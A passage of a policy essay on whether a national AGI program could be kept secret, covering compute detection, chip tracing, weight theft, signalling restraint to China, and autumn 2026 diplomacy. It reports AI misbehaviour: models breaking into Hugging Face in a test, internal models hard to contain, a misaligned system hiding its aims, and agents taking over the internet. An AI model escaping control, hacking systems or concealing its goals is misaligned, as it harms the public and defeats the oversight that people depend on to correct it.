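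They estimated that Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 7% of Colossus 2's, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide, but even its top is far below Colossus 2's computing power, which rules out a secret Chinese data center of that scale at Horinger.

The pictures revealed much less about what Huawei was doing there. Satellites can detect a data center without showing whether it is part of a national AGI program. Chinese documents suggested that the servers could both train large models and run them for customers. At another large site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

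In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that detection gets much harder below that. The threshold rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state were actively hiding a facility, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A site with 100,000 would draw about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

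In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) thinks electricity records could reveal much smaller groups of AI chips than satellites can. Parshall's example is the power company in British Columbia, which looked for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. It compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what the meters there recorded, and cut the thefts by more than 80%. Similar methods would require access to utilities' records. A government hiding its own program would be unlikely to give those to a rival, although the rival's hackers might get them.

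Whether a national AGI program could be kept secret depends on its size. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a full national effort could assemble the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, roughly 24 times the capacity of Colossus 2. Nobody could hide new buildings on that scale. A site with 100,000 H100s might escape notice, but it would have less than half a percent of that capacity, too little to justify calling it a crash program.

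### Chips and money

A program also needs chips, and very few companies make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the rest is traceable too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure is an upper limit on the number of chips in a hidden cluster, not an estimate, because most of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has looked up.

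The United States and China could find more chips if they cooperated. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips under a deal between the two governments. Out of 20.2 million chips, they would miss about 300,000, nearly three times as many as Huawei had running at Horinger. The project's members disagreed about hidden programs while working on the plan, and *Additional research for Plan A* notes "substantial uncertainty" about them. Without a deal, a rival would have to trace the chips from outside.

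Governments also have trouble buying chips secretly. In May 2026, OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in an AI incident monitor, summarized press reports of a legal but classified US program to buy AI chips and infrastructure for intelligence agencies such as the CIA. The $9 billion is small by the industry's standards, but it exceeds the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates for that campus so far, and is about 28 times the initial investments in the Genesis Mission.

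Reporters covering China's chip industry have made similar discoveries. In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, some of which Huawei had not yet made. The sources said DeepSeek meant to use the chips to answer users and had no current plans to train models on them, but outsiders can't verify this from the size of an order.

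The top-priority DX rating that the commission wanted for AI equipment would have made purchases even more visible. Suppliers who had to delay commercial orders, and the customers who had placed them, would have known that something large was under way.

### Missing papers and missing people

Flyorov's method would work less well against an American program today. He noticed the missing papers because American physicists had published freely until 1940. The leading American AI companies already leave much of their best work unpublished, so a Chinese analyst would learn very little from a few more missing papers.

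Leading Chinese companies publish their strongest models, so analysts would ask why if DeepSeek and Alibaba both stopped in the same month. At least in this respect, American officials could hide a national program more easily than Chinese officials could.

Hiding the researchers would be harder than hiding their papers. Many of the few hundred researchers at Aschenbrenner's secure site would be well known in a fairly small field, and their former colleagues, conference organizers and recruiters would probably notice within weeks that they were gone. An analyst could infer from their absence that a program existed and who was in it, and could guess at its methods from their specialties.

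Some of them would also talk. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews with staff among the ways to find a secret AI project, and rate these highly feasible within a year. Human sources are the only ones on this list that can easily reveal all four secrets. Moscow learned how the bomb worked from Fuchs, whereas satellite images would have shown only that Los Alamos existed.

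### Stealing the weights

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Fuchs delivered the design, because it still had to produce plutonium and build the weapon. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product. With enough chips, a rival could be running the model within days and using it for AI research. The theft could eliminate nearly all of an AGI program's lead at once, whereas Soviet espionage in the 1940s only shortened the United States' long lead.

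RAND has proposed five levels of security for AI laboratories. The highest, SL5, must withstand the world's most capable intelligence services. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes these as organizations of more than 1,000 hackers, human agents, saboteurs and logistics specialists, who can work on one target for years. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told AI Frontiers that a Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary that was pursuing its own AI project, such as China. If so, an American declaration that prompted Beijing to start such a project would also make the American one harder to protect.

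*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals, concludes that securing a national project "wouldn't be easy". A government could isolate the computers from outside networks and watch the staff closely. Katzke and Futerman point out that such measures are expensive, could put off the best researchers and would still leave people as a weakness. Staff can make mistakes, take bribes, give in to blackmail or change their minds about the project. Theodore Hall, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed secrets to the Soviet Union because he thought it would be dangerous for one country to have the bomb alone. Some AI researchers might come to think the same about superintelligence.

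### What would help to keep the secret

Much of the evidence so far concerns new buildings, but a program might not need any. It could rent or take over part of a commercial data center that analysts already know about and no longer question. Epoch AI notes that AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon under arrangements that are often secret, so even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity may not reveal who uses it. Commercial cover works best for a program of moderate size, because if the government took over a large share of several sites, paying customers would lose service and complain.

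A moderately sized program may also be able to achieve more than outsiders used to think. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of the computing power used to train them had typically been too high.

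This weakens the evidence from buildings, as a rough calculation shows. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s running constantly could perform 10^27 operations in two years, so they could perform 10^26 in about ten weeks. Horinger has about four times the computing power and would need less than three weeks, if its chips worked together as well as H100s do. Horinger is 7% of the size of Colossus 2, but an analyst who concluded from this that nobody could train a leading model there might be badly wrong. Analysts can still measure a program's size fairly well from satellite images, but size has become a poor guide to progress.

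The calculation covers only the final training run. Researchers use much more computing power on experiments. Most of these fail, but Kaplan calls the computing power used for them "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A program meant to discover better algorithms, and not just apply ones it already had, would need many more than 20,000 chips.

Companies also routinely hide their progress. In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after creating it, and he expected the gap to widen once AI could automate research. Leaders would want to avoid causing a public outcry, inviting regulation, or spurring competitors to race harder. Automation would also let a project continue with fewer people, so fewer could reveal it.

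*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists the usual reasons why runaway AI progress might be hard to keep secret: a company might need to serve its newest model to many customers to improve it, foreign spies would probably find out, and staff become more likely to talk as the stakes rise.

Events in November 2026 support the last of these. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed that the companies could release the models safely, and staff were still arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only. The public learned that the models existed and roughly how capable they were, though not how to build them, before the companies had decided what to do with them. A national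 program should leak less than a company, because its staff would need security clearances and could go to prison for leaking. But if they grew as worried as these employees, some of them would have a strong reason to leak anyway.

### How long could it last?

*How to Catch a GPU* sorts facilities by how easily outsiders could detect them but does not estimate how long one could stay hidden. A simple calculation shows how the risk of exposure grows with the number of people who understand the program. Suppose each of them has a one in 1,000 chance per year of revealing it to a reporter or a foreign spy, independently of the others. With 50 such people, the chance of exposure is about 5% a year. With 1,000, it is 63%. With about 105, it is 10%, the annual chance at which an earlier example favored concealment if takeoff came within four years.

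The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and people's decisions to talk are not independent, since one frightening test result could push dozens of colleagues to talk at once. Still, based on these numbers, a program with a few dozen knowledgeable staff would probably be much easier to keep secret than one on the scale of Los Alamos. A program that small becomes more realistic if AI systems do most of the research.

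The best recent example of a large technical secret is a Chinese government project in Shenzhen to copy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Reuters revealed it in December 2025 in *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*. Only the Dutch company ASML had mastered these machines. The project hired former ASML engineers, at least some of whom worked under false names, and isolated its teams from one another. Huawei coordinated companies and institutes with thousands of engineers. By early 2025 the project had a prototype that produced the right kind of light, though it had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

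China's aim of making its own chips was public, and Huawei recruiters had been calling ASML staff in the Netherlands since at least 2020. But the Shenzhen project stayed out of the press for up to six years, and its progress stayed secret for most of a year after the prototype was finished. In April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years". Reuters' sources later revealed the project's existence, its progress and some of its methods, but nothing that would let a foreigner rebuild the machine.

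This is fairly good evidence that a modern state can hide a national technical project from the public for years, even with thousands of people involved. It is weaker evidence that a state can hide one from spies, since Western agencies may have known before Reuters did. The prototype also filled a factory floor rather than several square miles, and most of the engineers probably knew only their own part. But projects that reporters never uncovered are missing from any list of examples, so the known cases make secrecy look harder than it is.

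The table gives rough judgments of how long each secret would last against a capable foreign intelligence service.

| | Crash program at giant new sites | Smaller program inside existing data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Months, and probably not until the machines are running | Perhaps a year or two, until an insider talks |
| Size | Soon known to within a factor of about four | Hard to estimate without an insider |
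| Progress | Months | Months, or longer if very few people know |
| Methods and weights | Methods leak in pieces, and weights last as long as the security does | Same |

The program that the commission described belongs in the first column, though it could never have kept its existence secret.

### The price of secrecy

Kokotajlo objects to secret AGI mainly because too few people would be looking for mistakes. If only a few dozen people may know about the newest systems, they alone have to work out whether the systems are trustworthy, while company leaders and a handful of officials decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House might bring in outside experts but would not want many, because each one could leak. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations and decided that it would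 not. He expects an AGI project to have arguments with similar stakes, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that does not share its makers' aims, run by people who think it does. His probabilities for the different outcomes are guesses, but his argument does not depend on them. A capable system with the wrong aims might try to hide them, and outsiders with no stake in the project's success would be more likely to notice than staff under pressure to hurry.

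Kokotajlo also worries about what the small group could do if the system obeyed them. They could use the system to take over the government, or just to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way, even if none of them had bad intentions at the start. He expects a project's leaders to bring the president in early and ask for help with security, which would make the president less of a check on them. If someone from the project later went public, the president would already see that person as a traitor.

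Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because it might make rivals race. He changed his mind partly because he thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, but the Chinese record up to early 2026 does not support that. He also thinks the Chinese government will find out anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps information from Americans. He writes, "Recall that Stalin was more informed about the Manhattan project than Congress", and the history of Soviet spying supports this second reason well.

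He recommends keeping the weights secret but telling the public that the systems exist and what they can do, and letting scientists study them and criticize the project's case that they are safe. Among other measures, companies would publish their best internal test results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use. The government would give up the two secrets it would probably lose first and concentrate on protecting the one that would help a rival most. But some of the 10,000 researchers might be working for a rival that wanted to copy the models, and the published test results would show how close the race was.

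Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks what could replace outside checks if Washington did bring AGI development under its own control. The paper, based partly on interviews with specialists, takes no position on whether it should. It proposes seven features:

- rules for getting warnings to the project's leaders quickly
- procedures that let both leaders and technical staff pause the work
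- a board of technical experts with power to block new training runs
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
- a division that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises, such as theft of the weights
- research on ways to verify an international agreement
- limits on how far AI systems may run the research themselves

The rules on warnings are the most detailed. Technical teams would report every few months, whenever they had increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue for them. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours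 to less than one.

Most of these measures could work inside a secret project and would be much better than nothing, but they are a poor substitute for outsiders. The auditors would depend on the project for their information and probably for their careers, and they could not ask a skeptical colleague elsewhere to repeat a test. The board would be the strongest check because Congress would give it legal authority over the project. Congress would have to know about the project to do that, so an American government could not follow this plan and also treat Congress as Groves did.

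Secrecy can also frighten a rival more than the truth would. As the table suggests, a rival would probably discover a large program's existence and rough size well before its progress or purpose. Chinese analysts might see a guarded gigawatt site with no named customers and have to guess its purpose. They might overestimate the program as badly as Americans once overestimated Soviet missiles, in which case a government would be blamed for running a crash program even if it was hiding only modest research.

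Even perfect secrecy about methods would not solve this. Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals who cannot keep pace by stealing a country's work have more reason to attack. Tight security also makes an attack easier in one way, because it tends to gather the researchers and machines in one place, where a single strike could destroy much of the program.

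## Could different words or conduct keep a rival from racing?

In the earlier assurance game, an American declaration cuts China's estimate that the United States will hold back from 80% to 50%, and China starts to race. Washington would have to raise the estimate above two-thirds to stop China from racing. Bayes' rule implies that it would need to do something that a government planning restraint is more than twice as likely to do as one planning to race. A promise alone is rarely enough, because a government planning to race would also promise restraint if that kept its rival out.

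### What makes restraint believable

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In Kydd's theory, a trustworthy state would return a rival's restraint, while an untrustworthy one would exploit it. To reassure the rival, a trustworthy state has to accept a sacrifice that an untrustworthy state would find too great.

The assurance game shows how hard it is to reassure a rival. Suppose China will hold back if it sees a certain act of restraint from the United States, and will race otherwise. If both countries race, the American government gets 2, whether it is sincere or opportunistic. A sincere government gets 4 from mutual restraint, so it would give up as much as 2 to perform the act. An opportunist gets 5 from racing alone, so it would give up as much as 3, planning to race once China has stopped. An act that requires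 the same sacrifice from both therefore can't prove sincerity, because the opportunist would make any sacrifice that the sincere government would.

The act has to lower the opportunist's payoff by more than 3 and the sincere government's by less than 2. A long delay in training might meet both conditions if the sincere government values the safety work it gets done in the meantime, while the opportunist just loses months of its lead. Admitting foreign inspectors might also work, since they are a bigger problem for a government that intends to cheat.

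Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 intermediate-range missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from both countries watched. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. Western governments could count the missiles and tanks, and a Soviet leader who still hoped to overrun Western Europe would have kept them.

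The country that is ahead in AI has a harder time being this convincing. If both countries stop, the leader keeps its lead, and it would still have that lead if it later broke its promise and started again. Its rival also can't count paused experiments the way inspectors counted missiles.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

The clearest attempt at restraint in autumn 2026 came from a company, Anthropic. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should make their models more capable at a slower rate. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

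Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with roughly the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because a China that pulled ahead could "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A country could lead in benchmark scores, robots or cyber defense, and Amodei does not explain how a small lead in models becomes military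 domination. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state.

Amodei's limit would also do little to reassure China. American companies would have less room to slow down as China caught up, so Chinese progress would speed them up even if China's motives were purely commercial. American restraint would be greatest when China was furthest behind. Bauschard shares Katzke and Futerman's worry that a very large American lead could push China to strike first.

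In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Amodei still rejected a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He again wanted both coordination with China on safety and export controls. But this time he also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China.

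But the delay probably uses up much less of the lead than that, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The group was more impressed by a second commitment, which Amodei called an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. It expects that keeping this up throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

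These estimates are the main reason to doubt that the training delay would reassure Beijing. A company determined to win could give up two or three days almost as easily as a cautious one. The delay may have hurt Anthropic's finances more than its capabilities, and a comment under StanislavKrym's post points out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might appeal to investors. A Chinese analyst also could not learn much about Washington's intentions from one company's training schedule.

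Amodei's words about China further weakened the signal. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

### What Washington and Beijing agreed to

Before his September summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit still produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

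If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call over the warning channel might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

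On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). None of this included a commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and accounts of that meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish guardrails for AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The two positions are consistent if he wanted a bilateral deal but not a global one. The next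 day Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved.

China's official account is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against its risks and keep it under human control. It does not mention guardrails or military decisions, although Xinhua was willing to report agreements, including one to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, but a promise that only one side has reported is a weak basis for trust. The promise would also add little to what Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, that humans should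 control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

American conduct that week was less cooperative than American words. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Bessent, in the same interview, wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chip controls might be sensible, but a Chinese official comparing the week's words with its actions would find that only the actions had required anyone to give something up.

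In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China and the United States both belong to the G20, and each might accept a British text more easily than one written by the other.

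| Who | Commitment by early December 2026 | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delay one training run, wait 14 days before using new models for capabilities research, and admit outside evaluators | Some time, money and privacy, though it can change its mind |
| United States and China | Hold talks and create a channel for warnings | No chips, research or speed |
| United States and China, according to Bessent | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Possibly some military freedom, but China's account does not mention it |
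| Britain | Seek a compact in 2027 | Nothing so far |

### Does it help to talk about danger?

A rival can verify a warning about the technology more easily than a promise of restraint. If Americans shared a test in which a model deceived its operators, Chinese researchers could run the same test on their own models. The planned exchange of testing methods could therefore do more to discourage racing than a joint statement would. Beijing seems open to such evidence, since *Qiushi* had warned that month of an intelligence explosion. The drawback is that a frightening test can also show how capable a model has become.

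The autumn speeches did not test this idea fairly. Xi talked about keeping AI under human control, while Trump repeatedly dismissed the fear that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi also gave up nothing by saying this, and his country would gain if the leading country slowed down. Amodei warned of a shared danger, but he also described a prize that China must not win first. As the earlier example of a prize and a hazard showed, a warning is much less effective when the speaker is still competing for the prize.

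In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how such messages affect the public by surveying 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that analysts believed a US–China arms race in AI was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles. One urged the United States to stay ahead, another warned that a race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third appealed to common humanity.

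Only the article about war clearly changed opinions. It reduced support for more US investment in military AI by roughly a quarter, while the call to stay ahead made little difference. About three in ten of those who wanted cooperation with China also wanted more military investment.

The experiment offers modest support for talking about danger. Even the control group read that a race was beginning, so the experiment cannot show what happens when nobody declares one. It also tested how Americans react to arguments about their own country, whereas a Chinese official would ask what the American speaker stood to gain.

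Policy exercises put people in more realistic roles. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players run governments and AI companies. Drawing on 43 sessions, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reported that races were destabilizing and that avoiding catastrophe depended on cooperation. But these findings were facilitators' observations, and the researchers did not compare games that opened with a race declaration to games that did not. Neither study tested Chinese officials.

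### Would restraint only help China catch up?

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) endorsed Trump's view that winning AI is what matters. If Beijing would race anyway, reassurance can't help, and an American slowdown would shrink the American lead. A three-month pause would use up a quarter to half of a 6–12 month lead.

The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies advance mainly by copying, because a leader that slows down gives them less to copy. A government can also limit its losses by slowing down in small steps and continuing only if the rival responds. But a government that plans to race anyway can take small steps at little risk too, so they are weak evidence of good faith. The AI Futures Project accepts a larger risk and would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate. If Beijing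 seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Beijing would find this pause much harder to dismiss than six weeks of restraint at one company, but it would also know that the Americans could not wait long.

Another objection is that companies race each other whatever governments say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes an outright race for market share and investors' money, which Anthropic was winning when it called for a slower pace. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the September proposal, but praise doesn't commit a company to slowing down. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to American rivals long before it loses ground to China. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

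A law could address both problems, because it would hold back all the American companies at once and Chinese officials could watch them lobby against it. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. Chinese officials would still need a way to check that the laboratories obeyed, since Amodei's embedded evaluators would report to Americans.
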